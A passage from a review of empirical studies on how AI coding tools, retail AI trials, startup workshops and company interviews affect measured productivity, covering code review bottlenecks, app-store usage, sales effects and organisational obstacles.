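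Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of other developers. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and by about 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase was shared by all developers, and may have come from better models and automated review or from something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

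There is little sign that people inflated the number, although a public target encourages them to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled, and those for bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's early result for mature projects.

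Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. That spending is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but labour productivity measures don't include it.

The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, and the company changed how it reviewed code:

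| Measure of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human reviewer rose from roughly 11 to about 99. Reviewers wrote comments on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with about 39, but most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

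The company started by adding AI to its existing process, giving developers a tool for writing code. It then redesigned the process by moving much of the checking from people to software and approving some changes automatically. If people had kept reviewing the same share of changes at the same pace, output could have risen only about 1.5 times, in line with the number of reviewers.

The share of pull requests that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author also did not become more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because reverts miss security flaws, slow decay in the code and faults that customers tolerate. The data used by He and colleagues did not cover outages or whether customers valued the new features.

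In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI review helped with quality and speed. But those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't.

### Finished work at 718 firms

He and colleagues measured output only up to merged code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also measured completed work, using records on 718 firms from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams. The records include the code that teams wrote and the tasks and whole features they marked as complete. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had just adopted AI with firms that adopted later or not at all.

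After firms adopted coding agents, which carry out longer tasks with some independence, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks and features rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Completed tasks did not become larger on average either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

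That result is compatible with a real gain of, say, 8%, which would be worth a lot to a firm with hundreds of engineers. The estimates also average over everyone at the firm, which partly explains why they are lower than estimates for individual users.

Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more pull requests needed revision. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision.

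### From lines of code to releases

The widest study of the whole sequence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). Demirer also worked on the chaining model and the three company trials. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and divides AI tools into three generations. Completion tools suggest the next lines. Supervised agents edit several files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

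Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of who used its tools. For other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public code, such as the settings file that Claude Code reads or the label that OpenAI's Codex puts on its work. They matched each new user with a developer who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool.

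| Stage | Completion tools | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | +30% |

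The study's best-known figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, come from the last column. They are sums of effects measured on different groups of developers, so nobody observed a single group making 180% more commits. The releases total leaves out autonomous agents because they could not publish releases themselves.

The release figures are also the least certain. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave those developers out of that row. Among users of supervised agents, releases rose 29% for those who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all for those who used GitHub's agent or Codex. This may be because Claude Code's early users were better programmers.

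The averages give every developer equal weight, whatever their output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. In the real data, the least active quarter of developers gained most from supervised agents (217%) and the most active quarter gained least (62%). A company's total output would therefore rise by less than the averages in the table.

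The increase in commits may reflect developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect, and users of the other, Docker, made 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of supervised agents.

### How Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage

Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as combining what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as checking, integrating and deciding what to ship. If *G* is how many times more work arrives at a stage, and people's effort there stays the same, the output of that stage multiplies by

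[0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that a small rise of 1% in incoming work raises the stage's output by 0.75%. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for people's effort at the next stage. The researchers chose both numbers to fit the results for completion tools, which help only with the first stage. Starting from 3.28 times as many lines of code and applying the formula repeatedly gives these gains:

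| Stage | Gain from the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

Even with unlimited free code, the same formula gives only about a 9.5% increase in releases. Once people at the later stages are fully occupied, writing code faster brings little further benefit. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the formula's maximum for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

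The good fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the researchers tuned two numbers to match five. They did not observe how much effort people spent at each stage. The model also assumes that effort is fixed, but a programmer who types less could review more. AI writing wordier code may explain part of the drop from lines to commits. Wordier code can't explain the drop from commits to releases, but a shortage of ideas worth releasing could.

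### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone used the extra software. They counted the new apps in four stores each month and measured how much people used them in their first three months. Apple's App Store doesn't publish downloads, so there they used the number of ratings.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Android store, which had been shrinking for years, began to recover. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration. But total use of new apps did not rise in any of the stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

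Demirer and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the new apps brought users little benefit, even through a better match with their tastes. If the share of apps reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten still rises as long as the total grows by more than half, and Apple's total had at least doubled by April 2026. Some people may also have found an app that suited them better without using apps more.

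These figures cover new apps from all developers except a few large platform owners, such as Apple and Google. They leave out updates to existing apps and companies' internal software, where most of the benefits of add-on AI in programming would appear. Flat use of new apps is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will produce a wave of successful new products, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of improving software that people already use.

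### Slow review, limited demand or delay

At least three explanations fit the narrowing from code to use, and they have different implications for companies.

If review and testing are the bottleneck, a company should spend any additional money there rather than on producing more code. Reviews got longer in Chen and Stratton's data, which supports this. The case is less clear for the company He and colleagues studied, which got round the bottleneck by automating review. Merged code doubled there, but nobody has shown that the number of finished products also doubled.

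Limited demand would mean that people had less use for extra software than programmers assumed. The flat use of new apps fits this explanation, since people have limited time for their phones. Inside a firm, limited demand should shorten the list of requested features and eventually reduce the number of programmers. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment, although for engineers they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. App stores could help to test whether weak apps or scarce attention explain the flat use by promoting a random sample of new apps. If people kept the promoted apps as often as they kept apps from 2023, quality would not be the problem.

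The gains may also take time to appear. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, and the study followed each new app for only three months. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach its target, although the average developer's gain levelled off after the first month of using AI. Over the first nine months, heavy users' output roughly tripled, average users produced 5% to 26% more, and light users gained nothing. The heavy users may have used AI more because they had more to produce.

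How long to wait depends on what makes the gains grow. He and colleagues associate larger gains with practice, and found no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. Early users of Claude Code gained much more after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while early users of Copilot, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. Both results are uncertain. He and colleagues, for example, had only 36 developers who were still not using AI after the last release they studied, so their comparison is very imprecise. A company that delays adoption can catch up by buying later if better models matter most, but it falls behind if practice does.

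Two studies would best distinguish between the explanations. In one, a company would give all its teams the same coding tools and assign extra reviewers and testers to randomly chosen teams. In the other, researchers would study the same developers and apps again two years later.

| Explanation | Teams with extra reviewers and testers | The same developers and apps two years later |
|---|---|---|
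| Slow review and testing | They ship more features, and customers use them | Releases still lag far behind code, unless companies have changed how they review |
| Limited demand | They may ship more, but customers use little of it | Releases may catch up, but use stays flat |
| Delay | Little difference at first | Releases and use both catch up |

All three may well matter. Limited user attention may hold back a consumer app, while months of testing may delay a bank's payment system.

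### Agents that finish whole tasks

Autonomous agents partly reverse the usual pattern, in which gains shrink at later stages of development. In Demirer and colleagues' table, they raise commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%, because they deliver complete pull requests themselves. They do the work up to the point where a person decides whether to accept it, so that decision should become the new bottleneck unless companies change it too.

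Some people already skip human review of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% for the same developers before agents existed, so agents don't account for the whole gap. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

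Removing review would let much more of the extra code through, and it produces the largest savings in the chaining model from the theory section, but it could also let errors through. METR's 1.8-fold speed-up came on a task that was easy to test, since anyone can time a program. No single number shows that a change to a billing system is right, and a mistake may take months to appear.

The existing studies do not establish how much agents can do. The adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study had all started by the end of 2025, Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026. Stronger models have appeared since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to Anthropic, one of the companies building those models. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found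 most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A more useful study would compare companies that let agents merge and release low-risk changes with companies that use the same agents but have a person review every change. If the first group had finished more features after a year, with no more outages or security failures, human review of low-risk changes would have been a limit that companies could remove. If the first group had merged more code but finished no more features, something else would be the limit, perhaps deciding what is worth building.

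## Experiments that measure company sales and revenue

Merging more code or closing more support chats helps a company only if customers pay more or the work costs less. Two teams of researchers have therefore measured sales directly in randomised trials. One team worked with an online retailer that added AI to seven existing processes. The other gave AI tools to 515 startups and taught half of them how other firms had reorganised around AI.

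### Seven additions to an online shop

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, studied one of the largest cross-border shopping platforms, which has hundreds of millions of buyers in more than 100 countries. The platform sells some goods itself, and small sellers offer the rest. Its managers chose seven processes where they thought AI was most promising. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform tested AI in each process by randomly choosing which customers, or in one case which products, got the version with AI.

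| Process | Before AI | With AI | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before buying | An automatic message that no agent was available | A chatbot answered | 45,000 customers | Sales +16.3% |
| Search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of the search words | AI translated what the shopper seemed to mean | 1.8 million customers | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Text written by people, often missing | A fuller description above the old one | 4.8 million customers | Sales +2.1% |
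| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 different messages | About 2.7 million different messages | 13.7 million customers | Sales +1.6%, which could be chance |
| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | AI rewrote the titles | 1.2 million products | Sales −4.5%, which could be chance |
| Payments that customers disputed | Three to five outsourced workers, mostly using templates | AI gathered evidence and wrote the defence | 30,000 customers | Success rate +15% |
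| Live chat | Agents in the Philippines answered in English | AI translated both ways | 200,000 customers | Satisfaction +5.2% |

These are trials of add-on use, because the platform left the surrounding work unchanged. Fang and colleagues analysed the five sales trials themselves but relied on the platform's analysts for the last two rows. One of the five researchers works for the platform, and two others consulted for it.

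Each percentage applies only to the people or products in its trial. For example, sales rose 16.3% among customers who asked a question before buying, but those customers account for a small part of the platform's sales.

### Why the effects ranged from nothing to 16.3%

The chatbot's effect looks large partly because the alternative was no service. The platform kept its human agents for customers who had already bought something. In two further groups, human agents answered the questions, or the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to a person. The reported effects imply these average sales:

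| Who answered | Sales per customer | Compared with no service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 | |
| Human agents | $1.89 | +12% |
| Chatbot alone | $1.96 | +16% |
| Chatbot first, then human agents if needed | $2.11 | +25% |

Most of the 16.3% gain therefore came from answering customers at all. The chatbot outperformed human agents by 3.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI's contribution was to lower the cost of answering these questions, which the platform had been unwilling to assign people to.

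The chatbot backed by human agents sold 11.5% more than human agents alone, although the evidence for that gap is weak. This version comes closest to process redesign, because it changed who handles which questions. Its 15-cent lead over the chatbot alone could also be due to chance.

The effect of AI product descriptions also depended on what the platform had before. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no text, because the Chinese suppliers mostly present goods in pictures. Among English-speaking customers, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that previously had no more than 50 words, and had no effect on products with longer descriptions. The search trial also covered languages that the platform's existing translation handled badly, so shoppers who search in English would probably gain less.

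The advertising trial failed. Google showed the adverts with AI titles 7.7% less often and shoppers clicked on them 10.3% less, both statistically significant drops. Fang and colleagues attribute this to using a model not trained for advertising, which dropped words that attract buyers, such as "New Arrival" from the title for a pair of sunglasses. This is plausible, but they did not test a model trained for advertising.

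A retailer whose agents already answer every question and whose products all have good descriptions would probably gain little from adding these two tools. Customers who had bought less on the platform also gained more than regular buyers, much as novices gained more than experts in the support-agent trials.

### The estimate of $5 per customer

Fang and colleagues estimated the annual value of the AI additions from the four trials with positive effects on sales. They scaled each effect in proportion from the trial's length to a full year, then added the results.

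| Process | Extra sales per customer in the trial | Multiplied by | Extra sales per customer in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before buying | $0.218 to $0.274 | 6 | $1.31 to $1.64 |
| Search | $0.0648 | 40.6 | $2.63 |
| Product descriptions | $0.0104 | 52.1 | $0.54 |
| Marketing messages | $0.0004 to $0.0010 | 365 | $0.15 to $0.37 |
| Total | | | $4.63 to $5.18 |

The lower figure for questions is from comparing the chatbot backed by human agents with human agents alone. The higher figure for marketing messages is adjusted because only 40% of customers in the AI group got an AI message.

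The total is a rough estimate. It assumes that a typical customer asks a pre-purchase question once every two months. If the typical customer asks once a year, the total falls to about $3.50 to $3.80. Search makes up half of the total, and the total applies results from three poorly served languages to everyone. The search estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about $0.13 to $5.13 a year. The total leaves out the advertising trial, which Fang and colleagues treat as a failure that the platform can easily fix.

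They compare the total with the growth of online shopping worldwide and find that it equals 5.5% to 6.2% of one year's growth in revenue per user. That growth was about $84 per user, and the total is a much smaller share of revenue itself. The sum still matters for a company this size, because even $1 a year per customer would bring in $100 million for every 100 million customers.

### Where the extra sales came from

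The clearest change was in the conversion rate, the proportion of customers who bought anything during the trial. Among customers with questions, the chatbot raised it from about 6.0% to 7.3%. Buyers with AI did not spend detectably more than buyers without it. They were also no more likely to return their purchases or leave bad ratings, which is some evidence that the AI had not led them to buy things they did not want.

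Conversion explains only part of the gain in search, however. The proportion of searchers who bought something rose 1.2%, while sales rose 2.9%. The rest of the gain came from slightly larger purchases and could be due to chance. If only the conversion gain is real, search adds about $1 a year per customer instead of $2.63.

Fang and colleagues suggest that AI expanded the market by making shopping easier. A customer who gets an answer about a kettle's voltage may buy a kettle she would otherwise have gone without. But she might otherwise have bought it from a rival, and the trial would record the same sale. Both explanations predict higher conversion with unchanged spending per buyer.

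The researchers checked whether customers bought less elsewhere on the platform and found no significant drop. They could not see purchases in other shops, and the trials, which lasted between a day and two months, were too short to rule out that customers had just bought sooner. Records of the same people's spending across all shops, such as card payments, could show how much of the sales gain came from rivals.

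This matters less to the platform than to the economy. If every retailer adds a similar chatbot, some of the gains will cancel out, although shoppers will still find things more easily.

### When extra sales count as productivity

If the kettle shop sells 3% more kettles at the same prices, with the same staff and equipment, its total factor productivity rises by 3%. Fang and colleagues apply this reasoning to the platform, where prices did not change and the staff running each process stayed the same, except for the few outsourced workers who had handled payment disputes.

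The reasoning holds better for the seven processes than for the whole company, because somebody has to buy, pack and deliver any extra goods sold. If goods and delivery cost 80% of the price, an extra $5 of sales leaves $1 to pay for everything else, including the AI. When the goods belong to an outside seller, most of the $5 goes to that seller.

The researchers also had no figures for the full cost of building and running the AI. In a later version, they changed "Firm Productivity" in the title to "Sales Productivity" and say that the estimates measure sales, not profit. The platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, and its requests to AI models rose from 50 million to over a billion a day within a year. The researchers see this growth as consistent with returns that exceed the costs. It is weak evidence, because many companies were expanding their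 use of AI before they knew whether it was profitable.

### Teaching startups where to use AI

The retailer's managers had already decided where to use AI. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning study what happens when a company has to discover where in its work AI creates value. They call this the mapping problem, and owning the tools does not solve it.

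The trial took place in an online training programme for young companies. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that about half of the 515 startups had launched a product and about a third had revenue. The typical team had four people. Every startup got about $25,000 in credits for AI models and other tools, and three hours of technical training a week.

The researchers randomly varied only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop and some related sessions. Founders of 260 startups studied standard topics, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea, while founders of the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised around AI. One of these, FazeShift, automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers and left only the exceptions to people. Another, Ryz Labs, has several AI tools build different versions of a product at once,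 then tests them with users in a single session.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI workshops | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | +44% (8.8 against 6.1) | Founders' weekly reports, after reviewers removed duplicates |
| Tasks completed | +12% | Founders' weekly reports, after the same review |
| Chance of winning paying customers | +18% | Founders' weekly reports |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Founders' weekly reports |
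| Outside investment sought | −39.5%, or about $220,000 | The amount founders expected to need |
| Staff sought | No change | The jobs founders expected to advertise |

Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Founders in the AI workshops built and prototyped more, but did not meet more customers or investors.

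Founders supplied all of these figures themselves. Both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate, including a competition for $100,000 in funding, so exaggeration alone should not create a difference between them. The fall in investment sought is more doubtful. The workshops used one company, Ranger, as an example of how AI lets a firm put off raising money. Founders who had just studied Ranger may have lowered their targets because of that example, whether or not they needed less capital. Nobody measured how much capital the startups later used.

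### Revenue gains at the top

The revenue gain was largest among the top 10% of startups by revenue. Startup revenue is very uneven, so a few firms can change the average a lot. For example, a group of ten startups might include five that earn nothing, four that earn $1,000 each and one that earns $10,000. If the last one earned $22,600 instead, the group's average revenue would be 1.9 times as high, with no change for the other nine.

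The trial's results were less extreme than that, since more startups won customers. But thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, reads a chart in the full paper as showing that 46.6% of the startups in the AI workshops had revenue, against 48.1% of the others. If so, the workshops did not raise the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from startups with revenue earning more.

Kim, Kim and Koning conclude that AI raises the upper limit of what firms can achieve. One possible mechanism, from Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, is that cheap prototypes let a team try many versions of a product before committing to one, which is worth most to a team that finds a very good one. A simpler reason is that building faster increases revenue only when customers already want the product.

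Luck could also have played a part. The top tenth of each group is only about 26 startups, and a single startup can grow very quickly. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue in ten weeks, using AI to check and price bids. The registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, a combined index of progress, and survival after six months. The evidence that founders found more uses for AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they nearly doubled their revenue.

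These results are compatible with the finding that AI helps weaker workers most. The trials with support agents ranked people by their performance before they got the tool, whereas the 90th percentile in the startup trial refers to revenue after the workshops. Startups that were further ahead at the beginning did not gain more than the rest.

### What the workshops tested

The researchers randomised what founders learned, and the founders then decided how to use it, so Nielsen goes too far in describing the trial as showing that startups which redesigned their workflows earned 90% more. According to the registered plan, the workshops also encouraged founders to use AI across the firm and build it into their products. Some of the extra revenue may therefore come from new applications, and some from add-on uses that founders had not thought of. thinkingaides points out that one category in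 the results, "Product and Strategy Design", combines AI features that customers pay for with AI that helps founders plan.

The researchers estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%, which compounds over the 2.7 extra uses to almost exactly the 1.9-fold difference. The estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses. This is doubtful, because the workshops also taught founders about pricing, team structure and when to raise money. A third group that studied good add-on uses, but not reorganising, would have shown how much the lessons on redesign contributed.

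The experiment did not measure the quality of the extra work either. thinkingaides gives the example of a startup that used an AI agent to write plans for clinical trials, which no expert checked. A mistake in such a plan might not be found for years, long after the ten-week experiment ended.

### From four founders to a large company

A large company can't change a whole process as quickly as a four-person startup, because it has approvals, old software and people whose jobs depend on the current process. There is some evidence that these obstacles make change difficult. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI, using data from 2017 and 2021, and found that productivity fell at first and rose later. The early losses were concentrated in older businesses, which MIT Sloan reports struggled to keep up basic practices such as monitoring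 production targets. The AI in this study was not generative, but the difficulty came from changing the work, so generative AI would not remove it.

Older firms also have advantages that the startups lacked. They already have customers, often have a backlog of orders that faster work could clear, and have more steps, hand-overs and approvals to remove. The startup trial does not show whether these advantages outweigh the cost of reorganising, so its 1.9-fold gain does not predict what an insurer or a bank would gain.

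The percentages from the two trials are also hard to compare because doubling the revenue of a startup that earns $10,000 adds $10,000, while a 2% gain in one process of a giant retailer can add millions. The retail trials are the better evidence that small additions pay at large companies, and can do so within weeks and without reorganisation. One of the researchers told Columbia Business School that small upgrades to search or customer support can lead to more completed purchases.

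In the startup trial, both groups had the same tools and technical training, so the founders in the standard workshops were held back by not knowing where else to use AI. The retailer faced this problem too. Its largest gains came where nobody had been doing the work, such as answering questions or describing products, and its managers misjudged the advert titles. But it could test each idea on thousands or millions of customers and drop the ones that failed. A startup with a few dozen customers cannot learn that way, which may be why an hour a week of learning from other companies' experience helped the founders so much.

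## Interviews and surveys inside companies

In both sales experiments, people inside the company had to work out where AI would help. Researchers can ask such people directly through interviews and surveys. These methods cover changes that no trial has randomised, such as merged jobs, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Fifty-eight customers of Anthropic

*Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic held with people at 58 American companies that use its Claude models. The companies included AI start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). The interviewees included executives, department heads and ordinary staff, and described almost 300 uses of AI.

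The researchers arranged these uses by how valuable interviewees said they were and how much organisational change came with them. Anthropic reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. According to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), simple additions such as presentation helpers and quick data queries were concentrated at the low end.

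Some companies merged jobs. One firm combined product management, design, programming and testing in a single role, and another had a single salesperson handle each customer from first contact to after-sales service, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of the study. Both changes remove hand-overs, which is the saving the chaining model predicts when companies redraw jobs around AI.

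Other companies moved people to tasks they had never had time for. For example, a construction project manager used to call every site each morning, collect progress reports and turn them into a daily summary for clients. An AI agent now does that, and the manager talks to clients about the problems that matter most.

These ratings apply to one use at a time, so they can't show which way of using AI yields more in total. Suppose a company gives 1,000 office workers an email tool that saves each 1.4 hours a week, the average in the Copilot trial. The tool saves 1,400 hours a week, the working time of 35 people. The company also reorganises a refunds team of 30 and doubles its output, the equivalent of adding 30 people. The refunds manager would call the redesign transformative, and most of the office workers would call the email tool mildly useful, although it saved more hours. The comparison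 assumes that the office workers put their saved time to use, which is doubtful for many add-on tools.

A director at a hotel services company told the researchers that small tools often don't lead to larger changes because "the individual doesn't have the authority to change the work." The same limit appeared in the Copilot trial, where workers cut the time they spent on email but not the time they spent in meetings.

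### What the uses brought

Some interviewees said whether a use had paid off, and how. The shares below cover only those uses, not all 300.

| What the use brought | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output, through faster work, better quality or new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefits to employees | 7% |
| No business value | 19% |

The first three figures come from 虎嗅网, and the last comes from the technology site The Decoder. AI Founders repeats The Decoder's reading of the data. The four figures add up to 100%, so the two 19% figures are probably separate categories, not one number that somebody misread.

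Roughly half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Each half was a little over a quarter of all the rated uses. These figures can't show how much new applications contributed, because new products are grouped with improved versions of old ones. They also don't separate adding AI to existing processes from redesigning those processes, because a company can speed up its work either way.

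Two thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, but only two had cut jobs because of automation. Hiring less is consistent with higher output if the companies were growing. A firm whose orders rise by 10% while its staff stays the same can report both more output and fewer new hires.

Nine companies had cut back on outside contractors, many of them abroad. A financial firm stopped using more than 100 overseas data and software workers. These savings would show up in a company's costs but not in its sales per employee, because contractors aren't on the payroll.

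Interviewees also described about 100 pieces of software that staff had built with AI, often without being programmers. Four in five automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and the rest replaced existing software. One team built a deal tracker in place of a product that cost $10,000 a year. These tools need maintenance, however. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruiting dashboard because a ready-made one cost $30 to $100 a month. Even two hours of upkeep a month, at $75 an hour for staff time, would have cost $150.

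### Checking as the most common complaint

AI Founders also relays The Decoder's count of the obstacles that interviewees mentioned.

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Two of the top three complaints concern checking. But of the 19% of rated uses that brought no value, only about 5 percentage points were cases where review work cancelled out the time savings. In other uses, checking presumably only reduced the gain.

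The low count for regulation is surprising, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules to hold back much of AI's effect. Perhaps companies avoid the uses that regulators would restrict, and so don't report regulation as an obstacle.

AI Founders concludes that companies should spend their next AI money on process redesign and reviewers instead of more licences. That is sensible where review is the slowest step, but a different step can be the slowest. For example, an equipment maker used AI to translate its product's screens into ten languages, then withdrew the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them.

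Programmers can run tests on AI-written code, and the customer-support software company in the previous studies had software review most of it. Few office tasks can be checked this way. One company's chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions that were not visible in the forecast itself. In an earlier round of interviews by Anthropic, an economist wanted AI to gather information for funding applications but could not trust it not to make things up. Checking each fact might take the economist as long as finding it.

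*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that non-technical staff at the company would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Nobody reads all of it, so staff need to know which outputs they can safely skip.

Often one person saves time by using AI and someone else has to check the output. Interviewees called this the "Claude grenade". At one firm an employee sent the IT team seven pages of AI-generated instructions, and elsewhere people used Claude to write to the whole company. Suppose a manager saves 40 minutes by having AI write a memo, but the memo is so long and vague that eight colleagues each spend an extra seven minutes on it. The colleagues lose 56 minutes in total, so the company loses 16 minutes overall, but the manager would report saving 40.

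Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues surveyed 1,150 American desk workers for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025). About 40% said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked polished but lacked substance, and that each case took almost two hours to deal with. These figures probably overstate the harm from AI, because recipients had to guess whether AI was responsible and colleagues also sent each other bad work before 2022. Some of the researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies.

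### Redesigns that staff refused

The interviews also include redesigns that failed. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes one at a law firm, where a software developer took less than a week to build an agent that checks for conflicts of interest between new and existing clients. Lawyers could request a check in plain language, and the agent ran it with the firm's existing software. But the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle conflict checks. Those staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and returned to its old process.

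The agent itself seems to have worked, but the firm had shifted the hard part of the work to people who had not agreed to do it.

Another company had AI analyse applications against its policies and pass the results to human reviewers. Managers wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases and planned to cut the next year's new reviewer posts by more than 90%. Some reviewers could already finish a case in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. One manager asked how to motivate staff to do twice the work, even if they could, and the company considered giving them gift cards.

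The reviewers were understandably reluctant, since they would have handled twice the cases for the same pay. Companies also often need experts to write instructions and judge results for AI that may replace them. One expert compared helping with the project to building their own coffin. At some firms, supervisors used AI reports of each person's workload and error rate to ask why someone had slowed down in a particular hour, which gives staff another reason to be wary.

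Small tools also met obstacles. One law firm's central team built automations that hardly anyone used, which interviewees called "zombie" apps. An accountant wrote a program to check that employers' pension contributions had reached the right investment funds, a job that had taken up to 80 hours of comparing records from dozens of systems. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the firm needed an outside supplier to build a proper version, and months later nobody was using the program. If it does eventually replace the 80 hours, it will be a large gain from a tool that leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

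These cases suggest that results vary more when companies redesign a process than when they add AI to an existing one. A company loses a licence fee if a presentation helper disappoints, but a failed redesign can waste months of work and damage staff goodwill.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Anthropic's researchers chose a varied set of companies, not a representative sample of American business, and all of the companies were paying customers. The sample therefore excluded firms that had tried Claude and given it up, so the 19% share of uses without value is probably lower than it would be among all firms that have tried AI.

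The same interviewees rated both value and organisational change. Someone who has led a reorganisation has reason to remember it as worthwhile, and a dramatic change is easier to recall than a minor convenience. Either bias would produce the reported pattern even if redesign were no better than adding AI to existing processes. The researchers had no trials or financial accounts to check the ratings against.

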